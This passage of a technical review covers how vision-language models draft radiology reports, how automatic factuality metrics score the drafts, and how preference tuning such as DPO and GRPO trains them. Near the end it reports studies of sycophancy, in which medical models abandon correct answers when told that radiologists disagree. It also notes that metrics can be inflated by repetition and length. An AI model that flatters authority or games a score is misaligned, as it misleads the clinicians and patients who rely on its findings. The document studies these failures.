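Neither group varied the resolution while keeping everything else the same. Their results show that models locate findings poorly, but that low resolution leads models to omit findings is still an inference. The effect of resolution is also hard to separate from the effect of rarity, because many rare findings are small.

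### How often current models make each error

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative blind comparison. The study used frontal chest X-rays from 478 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms between 2022 and 2025. Five VLMs drafted reports from the image alone. Three thoracic radiologists then rated these drafts and the radiologists' original reports in random order, without knowing who or what had written them.

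| Source of report | Contains information that one frontal X-ray cannot provide | Unacceptable, clinically significant disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% |

The first column covers invented comparisons, patient histories, side views and measurements. It leaves out most fabricated abnormalities, such as an opacity in a clear lung, because a frontal X-ray could in principle show one. To count those, Lim and colleagues compared the reports with CT scans taken on the same day. AIRead reported a lung opacity in 29% of patients whose CT showed none and missed the opacity in 22% of those who had one. Lingshu falsely reported an opacity in only 11% but missed it in 84%. MedGemma reported pleural effusion in 25% of patients without it and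 missed it in 28% of those with it. So a model that almost never invents a comparison can still report many abnormalities that aren't there.

CT shows things that an X-ray can't, so these figures overstate how many visible findings the models omitted. This matters most for rare findings. None of the five models reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs), but some may not have been visible on the X-ray.

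AIRead's advantage over the radiologists should also be treated with caution. Two of the senior researchers work for the company that makes AIRead. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, and some were written during a national doctors' strike that increased the workload of those still on duty. MAIRA-2 was also at a disadvantage, because it ran without the earlier scans and clinical information it was designed to use. In a 2024 review by Bannur and colleagues, a thoracic radiologist checked 20 MAIRA-2 drafts from a dataset that supplied clinical information but no earlier scans. The radiologist accepted 123 of 135 sentences unchanged and made 25 corrections, 15 of them for omitted findings. Two of the omissions were clinically significant.

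There is little evidence from blinded reviews of reports on other kinds of scan. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists reviewed 100 liver MRI cases, 40 with an AI draft and 60 with the original report. One accepted 75% of the drafts and 95% of the originals, and the other accepted 70% and 100%. They judged each report as a whole, so these rates do not separate fabrications from omissions.

The best recent figures for general-purpose models come from automatic checks, not radiologists. When Wang and Li asked for a description of all visible findings, 87% of GPT-5.1's responses and 96% of Gemini 3 Flash's contained at least one fabrication or omission. Across all three prompts, GPT-5.1 averaged about 1.6 fabricated and 0.5 omitted findings per response. Software counted these errors by matching keywords against labels taken from the radiologists' reports, so if a model reported a real abnormality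 that the radiologist had left out, it would count as fabricated.

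## How factual accuracy is scored

Researchers test drafting models on thousands of X-rays, too many for radiologists to check every draft. They therefore use clinical-factuality metrics, which automatically score how well a draft's medical content agrees with the reference report. On some test sets of chest X-ray reports, the best metrics now rank drafts in nearly the same order as radiologists do. These metrics do worse on omissions and statements of uncertainty.

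### Counting shared words

Suppose the reference report contains the sentence "There is no pneumothorax on the right side" and the draft has "There is pneumothorax on the right side". ROUGE-L, a standard score for machine-written text, finds the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order. Here that series is seven words long. It covers all seven words of the draft (a precision of 1) and seven of the eight words in the reference (a recall of 0.875). The F1 score combines the two:

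F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.93

The draft "The right pleural space is free of air" is correct but shares only "the right" with the reference, so it scores 0.25. BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, has the same weakness.

Schwartz and colleagues tested metrics on ReXVal, a set of 200 candidate reports in which six radiologists counted errors. For pairs of reports on the same X-ray, they checked whether each metric gave the better score to the report with fewer errors. ROUGE-L did so for 50% of pairs and BLEU for 45%, no better than guessing.

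### Comparing labels, entities and relations

CheXbert F1 compares the findings in two reports instead of their wording. CheXbert is a language model that reads a report and marks each of 14 labels, such as pneumothorax, fracture or support devices, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The F1 score measures how well the labels for the generated report match those for the radiologist's report. Omitting the "no" from "no pneumothorax" affects the score because it changes the label from absent to present. But the labels don't record which side a finding is on or how large it is, and many findings have no label.

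Many researchers use only five of the labels, which *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists as atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Pneumothorax isn't among them, so scoring with these five would miss the most urgent error in the draft for the patient with the new central line. The labeller also makes mistakes. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports that CheXbert's performance varied on the developers' own dataset and that they built a second labeller.

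RadGraph F1 covers more of the text. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the steps:

1. A model turns each report into a graph. The nodes are clinical entities, such as "effusion" or "pleural", each with a type that shows whether it is anatomy or an observation, and whether the observation is present, absent or uncertain. The edges are relations, such as "effusion" being located at "pleural".
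2. Software counts the nodes that have the same text and type in both graphs, and calculates an F1 score.
3. It does the same for edges with the same start, end and type.
4. The result is the average of the two F1 scores.

The text has to match, so "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" count as different findings. The model that builds the graphs also makes errors. Its F1 against human annotations is about 0.73–0.82, according to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*. Published drafting systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49, and there is no accepted threshold for a safe draft.

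RadCliQ is a weighted combination of other scores. Yu and colleagues chose the weights to predict how many errors radiologists would count, so a lower score is better. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists four components: BLEU, RadGraph F1, a similarity score based on CheXbert, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. *Faithful AI in Medicine* lists only BLEU and RadGraph F1. Either version produces a single number that doesn't show which finding was wrong.

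### Counting matches and errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, used a language model as the judge. They had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller open model to reproduce its answers. The judge reads the reference and the draft, counts the findings that match, and sorts the errors into Yu and colleagues' six categories, separating clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. The score is:

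GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If nothing matches, the score is 0. Insignificant errors have no effect.

The draft for the patient with the central line has four matches if the judge counts the line, the position of its tip, the normal heart and the left effusion separately. It has one fabrication (the opacity) and one omission (the pneumothorax). The table shows how the score changes with the judge's choices.

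| Case | Matched findings | Significant errors | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fabrication and one omission | 4 | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Two omissions instead | 4 | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| "Unchanged" also counts as a significant error | 4 | 3 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| The line and its tip count as one finding | 3 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| The draft repeats its four correct findings, and the judge counts them again | 8 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

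The first two drafts get the same score, though they would mislead a doctor in different ways. The last draft is longer than the first but no more accurate. Corbière and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by repeating the text of each of the 200 ReXVal candidates. The average GREEN score rose by 0.08, so the judge counts some repeated findings again. This double counting becomes a serious problem when developers train a model to raise the score.

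### Weighting errors by harm

CRIMSON, by Baharoon and colleagues, leaves out normal findings and turns its four harm grades into weights: 1 for urgent, 0.5 for actionable but not urgent, 0.25 for non-actionable and 0 for expected or benign. The basic formula is:

CRIMSON = (credit for matched findings − weight of fabricated findings) / total weight of findings in the reference

A finding that matches the reference report earns its full weight, or less if the draft gets an important detail wrong. A rescaling step keeps negative scores above −1. If the reference contains an important abnormality, a report with only normal statements scores 0, so a draft that scores below 0 is worse than one that reports everything as normal.

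In the example, suppose the judge grades the pneumothorax as urgent, the effusion and the fabricated opacity as actionable, and the correctly placed line as non-actionable. The reference weights total 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The draft earns 0.75 for the effusion and the line and loses 0.5 for the opacity, so it scores 0.25/1.75 = 0.14. A second draft that reports the pneumothorax and the line, misses the effusion, and includes the same fabricated opacity scores (1.25 − 0.5)/1.75 = 0.43. GREEN would give both drafts 0.67.

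If the judge also treats "unchanged" as a significant mistake about the effusion, the credit for the effusion halves and the first draft's score drops to 0, no higher than a normal template's.

### Tracing each error to its source

A single number is hard to audit, so some newer metrics record each comparison. RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced with MAIRA-2, splits the draft and reference reports into short statements. A language model checks whether the reference supports each statement in the draft, which exposes fabrications, and then whether the draft supports each statement in the reference, which exposes omissions. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) explains that RadFact can also score whether the boxes a model draws on the image are in the right place. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes a CT version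 that can leave out statements about normal anatomy.

RadMatch, by Corbière and colleagues, extracts the findings from each report, matches them, and grades the differences on ten attributes such as side, size and certainty. Its main score is the number of clinically significant errors. Radiologists reviewed 1,091 of its decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it flagged were real, though not always clinically significant.

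The extra steps make the score easier to check but not more accurate. When the researchers simply asked the same language model how many significant errors a draft contained, its answers agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch did on three of the four test sets and better on the fourth, when they counted all errors.

The choice of judge also affects the result. With different language models of similar quality as judges, RadMatch found between 1.40 and 1.62 errors per report in the same ReXVal candidates. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, written at the FDA, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) warn that a judge's errors carry over into the assessment of the model under test. They also list known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for text generated by the judge's own model. They suggest that automatic judges could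 complement human review but not replace it in safety-critical uses.

### Checking the image instead of a report

RadRef, by Schwartz and colleagues, needs no reference report. For each of 69 possible findings, a VLM answers two opposite questions about the X-ray: whether the finding is present, and whether the chest is free of it. A second VLM writes five descriptions of the image without any hints. Software combines the answers into a probability for each finding. A language model then reads the draft and marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned, and the draft earns points as follows:

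- Asserting a finding earns its probability minus 0.75.
- Denying it earns 0.25 minus its probability.
- Leaving it out earns 0.

In one case, MAIRA-2 reported a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest), and the VLM gave this finding a probability of 0.36. This lowered the draft's score by 0.39 points before weighting. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the scan, but it does not score a finding's side, severity or change over time.

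RadRef's accuracy depends on how well its underlying model reads the image. It ranked 73% of ReXVal pairs correctly with MedGemma-27B but only 43% with the smaller MedGemma-4B, which is worse than guessing. The image-reading model could also make the same mistakes as the drafting model if both were trained on the same images.

### How well the scores agree with radiologists

The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of reports matches the radiologists' error counts. The middle four columns give Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings, using values that Corbière and colleagues collected or recalculated. The last column, from Schwartz and colleagues, gives the share of ReXVal report pairs for the same X-ray that each metric ranked correctly, excluding ties.

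| Metric | ReXVal, all errors (200 reports) | RadEvalExpert, significant errors (624 reports) | RadPref, significant errors (200 reports) | MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors (300 reports) | ReXVal, same X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 45% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 50% |
| CheXbert F1 | – | – | – | – | 59% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 65% |
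| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 | – |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 74% |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 73% |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 77% |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | – |
| RadRef | – | – | – | – | 73% |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 | – |

ReXVal is the most widely used of these tests and the easiest to score well on. Word count alone reaches a tau of 0.59 on ReXVal, higher than RadGraph F1 or RadFact, because longer candidate reports contain more errors. *ReEvalMed* reports that the six radiologists agreed much less about specific error types than about totals. The average correlation between pairs of radiologists for significant omissions was only 0.41–0.45.

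RadEvalExpert, which comes with the *RadEval* (2025) software for calculating these metrics, is more realistic because three drafting models wrote the reports. Word count scores 0.24 there, about the same as CRIMSON and RadFact and above GREEN. Only RadMatch clearly beats word count in the table. Part of RadMatch's advantage comes from separating studies with more errors from those with fewer. When only drafts for the same study are compared, its lead over CRIMSON shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10.

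Most of these comparisons come from people who built one of the metrics. Most of the RadMatch researchers work for Raidium, a company in Paris. Baharoon and colleagues also wrote a test of 30 difficult cases. CRIMSON passed all 30 and GREEN passed 10. But they designed the cases around the principles behind CRIMSON, such as ignoring normal findings, so the results show that CRIMSON works as they intended but not how often it is right in practice.

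Error counts also don't fully predict which draft a radiologist would prefer. Ostmeier and colleagues asked two radiologists to choose between two machine drafts for each of 100 X-rays, and excluded cases where they disagreed. The GREEN score matched the radiologists' choice 62% of the time, and GREEN's plain error count matched it 57% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

Schwartz and colleagues' reader study of 100 real drafts examines false findings and omissions separately. CRIMSON's ranking of drafts by false findings matched each reader's for 76% of pairs. GREEN's ranking matched one reader's for 52% of pairs and the other's for 59%, neither reliably above chance. For omissions, most metrics matched one reader on 60–64% of pairs, but none matched the other reliably more often than chance. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model misses few findings.

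The evidence for other kinds of scan is weaker. The reports in MetricEval-BodyCT are real chest and abdominal CT reports that a language model rewrote with deliberate errors, so they may not resemble real drafts. On this dataset, RadMatch agrees with the radiologists slightly more than they agree with each other, but only because they often disagreed about which errors were significant. On the total number of errors, the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.69, while RadMatch's agreement with them was 0.53.

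### When the reference report is incomplete

All of these metrics except RadRef treat the reference report as the truth, so they penalise a true finding that the radiologist overlooked. If the example draft also correctly described a rib fracture missing from the reference, its GREEN score could fall from 4/6 to 4/7.

In one CT study that Corbière and colleagues describe, a model reported a catheter running from the oesophagus into the stomach. The reference report did not mention one, so RadMatch counted an error. But the patient had a breathing tube, and such patients often have a feeding tube too, so the radiologist may have left it out of the report.

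Corbière and colleagues tested how much incomplete reference reports could affect their finding that most CT models make a greater number of significant errors than a fixed normal report. They calculated what share of the best model's unsupported claims would have to be acceptable for it to match the normal report. The share was 3% on one abdominal dataset, Merlin-CT, so a few omissions in the reference reports could change the result. On two other datasets, it was 43% and 69%. If the claims were true findings that the radiologist had left out, about half of those shares would be enough, because the normal report would have missed them too. Even so, incomplete references are unlikely to explain the result on those two datasets.

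The style of a reference report can also change the score, even when the report leaves out nothing important. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reference reports in other styles, for example by condensing the normal findings. Thirteen radiologists helped check 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, and the consensus was that 98.8% of the rewrites kept the clinical meaning. The researchers then used RadCliQ to compare nine drafting models on MIMIC-CXR. With the condensed references, CheXOne rose from third place to first and Libra dropped from first to second, although the drafts were the same, so RadCliQ partly measures whether a model writes like the radiologists at one hospital.

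Checking the image avoids these problems but introduces others. RadRef gave 23% of the radiologists' own reports a lower score than an empty report. Schwartz and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the reports or the image model were wrong, but the share changed by 15 percentage points when they used a different image model, which suggests that the image model caused many of the low scores.

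### Hedged statements

Radiologists often express uncertainty, and their wording matters to the doctor who reads the report. *ReEvalMed* gives the example of a reference report that calls pneumonia "radiographically indeterminate" and a draft that calls it definite. This is a significant error because the doctor may treat a disease the patient doesn't have. Changing "possible" to "likely" is usually a minor error.

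The metrics handle such statements in different ways:

- CheXbert has an "uncertain" label, and whoever calculates the F1 score has to decide whether it counts as present.
- RadGraph marks an observation as uncertain, so "possible effusion" and "effusion" do not match.
- GREEN's six error categories do not include uncertainty, which leaves the decision to the judge.
- CRIMSON penalises a difference in certainty only if it could change treatment.
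- RadMatch also grades certainty, but if the reference reports a critical finding as definite, any hedge in the draft makes the match incorrect.
- RadRef treats a hedged finding as present.

Hedging does little to reduce the penalty for reporting a finding that is absent. When Corbière and colleagues added three hedged abnormalities to each ReXVal candidate report, RadMatch counted 2.3 extra errors on average, and GREEN fell by 0.32. If the finding is real, a hedged statement earns no more credit than a definite one, so a model gains little under these rules by expressing doubt.

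The overall scores are also a poor measure of whether a draft expresses the right amount of doubt. In MetricEval-BodyCT, 14% of the errors radiologists recorded concerned certainty. The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many certainty errors each report had (0.59), but no metric's overall score correlated above 0.09 with that number. Only 40 of the 100 studies had candidates that differed in their number of certainty errors.

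None of the metrics has a category for "cannot be assessed", which describes the image rather than the disease. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) made the same distinction when it removed "difficult to assess" from its list of hedging phrases. Suppose the X-ray cuts off the top of the lung, and the draft says that a small pneumothorax there cannot be ruled out. If the radiologist saw the pneumothorax on a second image, a judge could count the careful draft as having omitted it, just like a draft that never mentioned the problem. With RadRef, the statement would have to be labelled asserted, denied or unmentioned, and the closest label, "unmentioned", earns no credit.

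### Whether the scores reward guessing

Suppose a model puts the probability of a finding at p. Whether mentioning it raises the expected score depends on the metric. For GREEN, let m be the number of matches so far and e the number of significant errors. If a real finding counts as a significant omission when the draft leaves it out, the expected scores are:

With the claim: (m + p) / (m + e + 1)

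Without it: p × m / (m + e + 1) + (1 − p) × m / (m + e)

Adding the claim raises the expected score when p is greater than g / (1 + g), where g is the score so far, m / (m + e). The threshold is 50% for a perfect draft, 40% for a draft at 0.67, and 20% for one at 0.25, so worse drafts gain more from unlikely guesses. CheXbert F1 is similar: adding a label raises the expected score when the label's probability is more than about half the current F1 score.

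CRIMSON sets a higher threshold for mentioning an uncertain finding. If a draft correctly describes the line and the effusion but omits a possible pneumothorax, adding it raises the expected score only if its probability exceeds about 68%. For a less urgent finding with a weight of 0.5, the threshold is about 63%. A doctor would want the reverse, since a possible pneumothorax is worth mentioning at a much lower probability than a possible minor abnormality. RadRef's threshold is 75% for every finding.

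Schwartz and colleagues used four metrics to compare MAIRA-2's drafts for 150 X-rays with an empty report, counting each tie as half a win. The empty report won in 11% of cases under GREEN, 21% under CheXbert F1, 31% under RadRef and 55% under CRIMSON. A developer choosing between models would tend to favour the one that reports more if they used GREEN, and would more often favour the one that reports less if they used CRIMSON.

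## How preference tuning works and where the preferences come from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model only on good reports, but it can also make bad ones more probable. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed this effect in a small text model, using pairs of chatbot answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. When they trained the model on only the preferred answers, both the preferred and the rejected answers became more probable, and the rejected ones sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones.

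The same can happen with radiology reports because a wrong report shares nearly every word with a correct one. A model that learns to write "small left pleural effusion" also learns most of what it needs to write "small right pleural effusion". Preference tuning can show the model that the second phrase is a mistake, which SFT never does.

### From choices to a loss

Most forms of preference tuning start from the same goal. Suppose that every report y for an image has a reward r(y), a number that is higher for better reports. Training should then maximise:

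average reward − β × KL(model, reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model after SFT and is unrelated to the reference report. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from that copy's. It starts at 0 and grows as the model changes. Without the KL penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that receives too high a reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

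People find it easier to choose between two reports than to give each one a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, links the two:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Two reports with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a report whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance.

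The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from the two formulas above:

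1. For any reward, a known formula gives the model that best meets the goal: π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to report y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and Z is a constant for each image that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
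3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both reports describe the same image, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels. This matters because calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible report.
4. Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability.

Let a be the preferred report's gain in log-probability compared with the reference model, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and let b be the same quantity for the dispreferred report. The loss for one pair is:

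DPO loss = −log σ(β × (a − b))

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so a and b are both 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, a has risen to 2 for the preferred report and b has fallen to −3 for the dispreferred one. The gap is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474. The preferred report is now about 7 times as likely as it was before training, and the dispreferred one is about one-twentieth as likely.

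The pair also has less influence on the next update, because DPO scales each pair's effect by the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the wrong choice, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this scaling, training can ruin the model's output.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two gains. If the preferred report had lost 1 unit and the dispreferred one had lost 6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the preferred report had become less likely. One remedy is to add the SFT loss for the preferred report. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods, including two versions of DPO with this addition, in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*.

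### When two reports share most of their text

A report's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The draft for the patient with the new central line could have two versions, a preferred one containing "Small left pleural effusion." and a dispreferred one containing "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged." The versions are identical through the word "effusion", so each token up to that point has the same probability in both. These tokens add the same amount to a and b, so they cancel.

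The first tokens to affect the loss are the full stop in one version and the comma in the other. The sentences after that are identical, but the text before them differs by a word, so their effects on the loss cancel only approximately. A pair that differs in one line therefore focuses nearly all of the training on that line, most precisely when the line is near the end.

If the wording of two reports differs from the first sentence on, no such cancellation occurs. One may be better because it mentions the pneumothorax, but it may also be shorter and use different stock phrases. The DPO loss does not distinguish between these differences, so the model can lower the loss by learning the style.

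Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, looked at which words DPO affects. They tuned a model with three methods and measured how much each raised the probability of the same words in correct chest X-ray reports. DPO produced the largest increase for medical words in only 14% of the reports, compared with the third or so expected if the methods were equally good. Their own method, FIRE-MPO, produced the largest increase in 59%. FIRE-MPO learns only from the tokens that differ between the preferred and rejected reports. Because there are few of these, it also needs a strong penalty for changing everything else. Without the penalty, its GREEN score fell by 22 points out of 100.

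### Four alternatives to DPO

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with four related methods for drafting chest X-ray reports. In the table, a and b mean the same as above. KTO is Kahneman-Tversky optimization, IPO is identity preference optimization and ORPO is odds ratio preference optimization.

| Method | Loss | Needs pairs | Needs a reference model | Training time compared with DPO |
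|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(a − b)) | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Length-controlled DPO | −log σ(β(a − b) + α × (preferred length − dispreferred length)) | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| IPO | (a − b − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| KTO | 1 − σ(βa − z) for a good report, 1 − σ(z − βb) for a bad one | No | Yes | 2.2 |
| ORPO | −log p(preferred) − λ log σ(log odds(preferred) − log odds(dispreferred)) | Yes | No | 0.7 |

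Length-controlled DPO is meant to stop a model from learning that longer reports are better. When the preferred report is longer, its length term lowers the loss from the start, so the pair has less effect on the model. With α at 0.01 and a difference of 20 tokens, the term is 0.2, which reduces the pair's initial influence by about 10%.

The DPO loss continues to fall as the gap between a and b widens, so training can keep pushing the probabilities apart. IPO instead sets a target of 1/(2τ) for the gap and penalises overshooting it.

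KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each report. Such labels could be easier for a hospital to collect than pairs, for example by recording which drafts radiologists accept and which they rewrite. In KTO's formula, z is the average drift from the reference model, so a good report has to gain more than the average.

ORPO combines SFT and preference tuning in a single stage by adding a preference term, weighted by λ, to the SFT loss. The term compares the odds of the two reports, p/(1 − p), where p is a report's average probability per token (a geometric mean). If p is 0.8 for the preferred report and 0.5 for the other, the odds are 4 and 1, and the term adds −log(4/5) = 0.22 to the loss when λ is 1. Because p is an average, a report's length does not directly change it. *RainbowPO* (2024) counts this as a form of length control, but Hein and colleagues do not.

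### GRPO and fresh samples

The methods in the table usually learn from reports collected before training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write new reports as it trains. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, used it for chest X-rays as follows:

1. The model writes several reports for one image, with some randomness so that they differ.
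2. Software gives each report a reward. Lu and colleagues first used only the F1 score for the 14 CheXbert labels, then added a small bonus for wording close to the reference report.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the report's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens in reports with a positive advantage more probable and those in reports with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much one update can change.
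5. The updated model writes new reports, and the cycle repeats.

For example, suppose four reports earn rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the first report and less likely to produce the last.

If all four had earned 0.5, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from that image. Lu and colleagues therefore favoured images for which ten reports from the SFT model gave differing diagnoses. Even a random 20% of the training data worked about as well as all of it.

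GRPO also gives every token in a report the same advantage. If the best of the four reports correctly describes an effusion but fabricates a rib fracture, the update reinforces both. Over many groups, the fabrication should lower the reward often enough for the model to unlearn it, but this is inefficient. To address this, Lu and colleagues increased the advantage for words that strongly influence the CheXbert labels.

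Fixed pairs show errors that the model, or some other author, made before training began, so they may not cover new errors the model makes as it changes. Fresh samples always contain the model's current errors, but each one needs a score straight away. Radiologists can't score them fast enough, so the reward is nearly always automatic. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes a compromise: a model writes reports, metrics rank them, the model trains on the resulting pairs, and the process repeats.

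Reinforcement learning usually follows SFT instead of replacing it. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compares the two methods, alone and combined, on MIMIC-CXR. Reinforcement learning alone reached a RadGraph F1 of 0.198, below the 0.236 for SFT alone, although it did slightly better on two other measures. SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best scores overall, probably because the model first learned the format and vocabulary of a report.

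### Who or what decides which report is better

A radiologist can look at the X-ray and judge which of two drafts is better, but labeling enough pairs takes a long time. *Decoding large language models for radiology* reports that the need for so much feedback from radiologists has held back RLHF in the field. Hein and colleagues trained one of their models on about 148,000 examples. At two minutes per pair, a radiologist would need nearly 5,000 hours to label one pair for each example. The labels would also be inconsistent, since the two radiologists in Schwartz and colleagues' reader study often disagreed about which draft had more errors.

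Radiologists more often judge the finished model. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), a radiologist compared drafts for 100 X-rays from a model before and after tuning. The radiologist preferred the tuned model's draft for 33 X-rays and the original model's for 7, and the other 60 were ties.

A developer can also create a preference pair by editing part of a single report. For FIRE-MPO, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues started with the model's own answer. If it contained a medical error, they replaced only the incorrect statement and used the corrected version as the preferred one. If it was correct, they inserted a plausible error to make the dispreferred version. Both versions keep the model's style, so most of their text cancels in the loss.

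They also made a second kind of comparison by obscuring the abnormality in the image with random noise. For the altered image, they reversed the preference, which penalises the model for giving the right answer without the evidence for it. This addresses the problem that ordinary pairs can reward a lucky guess.

Edited pairs cover only the errors the editor thought of. A model trained on pairs with left and right swapped may still miss pneumothoraces, and it learns little from an inserted error it would never have made. The approach suits errors that are easy to define. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* applies it to invented comparisons with prior exams, using a version of the loss that weights some words more heavily.

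Preference pairs can be made by using a metric to rank reports sampled from a model. Hein and colleagues had CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, write four reports for each training example. They scored each report against the reference report, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair, and dropped the example if all four scores were equal. This method is inexpensive, and the pairs contain errors that the model itself makes.

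However, the preferred report is only the best of four. With GREEN as the metric, the preferred reports averaged 0.63 and the dispreferred ones 0.26, so even the preferred reports contained many errors. They were also 7% longer on average than the dispreferred ones, and 19% longer for a newer version of the model, CheXagent-2. A model can learn from such pairs to write more, whether or not the extra text is accurate. The choice of metric also affects which report is preferred. In one example from Hein and colleagues, the report with the highest GREEN score had the lowest score on BERTScore, a measure of similar wording.

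The simplest preference pairs use the radiologist's report as the preferred one and the model's draft as the dispreferred one. They require no editor or metric, but the two reports usually differ in length and style as well as accuracy. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found that a model tuned this way copied the length of the reference answers and got better at telling the preferred answers from the dispreferred ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve. Like SFT, these pairs can also teach a model to write "unchanged" even when it has not received an earlier scan.

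Kim and colleagues' benchmark does not show a clear winner among the automatic sources. They tuned two medical VLMs on pairs built from 10,000 general medical examples, then measured the share of statements in MIMIC-CXR reports that the models' drafts conveyed. LLaVA-Med's drafts conveyed 15.8% before tuning. Seven of the nine tuning methods lowered that figure, and the best raised it to 18.3%. That method paired the best and worst of 20 sampled answers, ranked by ROUGE-L, which only compares wording. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, all nine results were within about one percentage point of the original 21.8%. Pairs built from radiology reports might work better.

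Manual checks gave more favourable results, but they covered image captions rather than reports. After DPO, the share of LLaVA-Med's captions with serious misinterpretations of the image fell from more than 80% to 50%. The share with minor ones rose from 7.5% to about 30%, so some of the improvement came from errors becoming less serious.

### Does tuning on human approval make models agree too readily?

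People may prefer an answer because it sounds certain or supports what they already think, and a model tuned on their choices could learn to give such answers. *EchoBench* (2025), a test for medical VLMs, cites research from the AI company Anthropic that found this bias in human judgments. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. In radiology, it could lead a model to report pneumonia because the referring doctor suspected it, or to withdraw a correct finding when a radiologist questions it.

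Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six vision-language models on 1,151 medical image questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they told it in three separate conversations that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a professional guideline disagreed. On one set of radiology questions, Qwen3-VL kept its answer in all three conversations for 0% of questions, MedGemma for 3% and IDEFICS2 for 30%. The models that seemed to rely most on the image also tended to change their answers most often.

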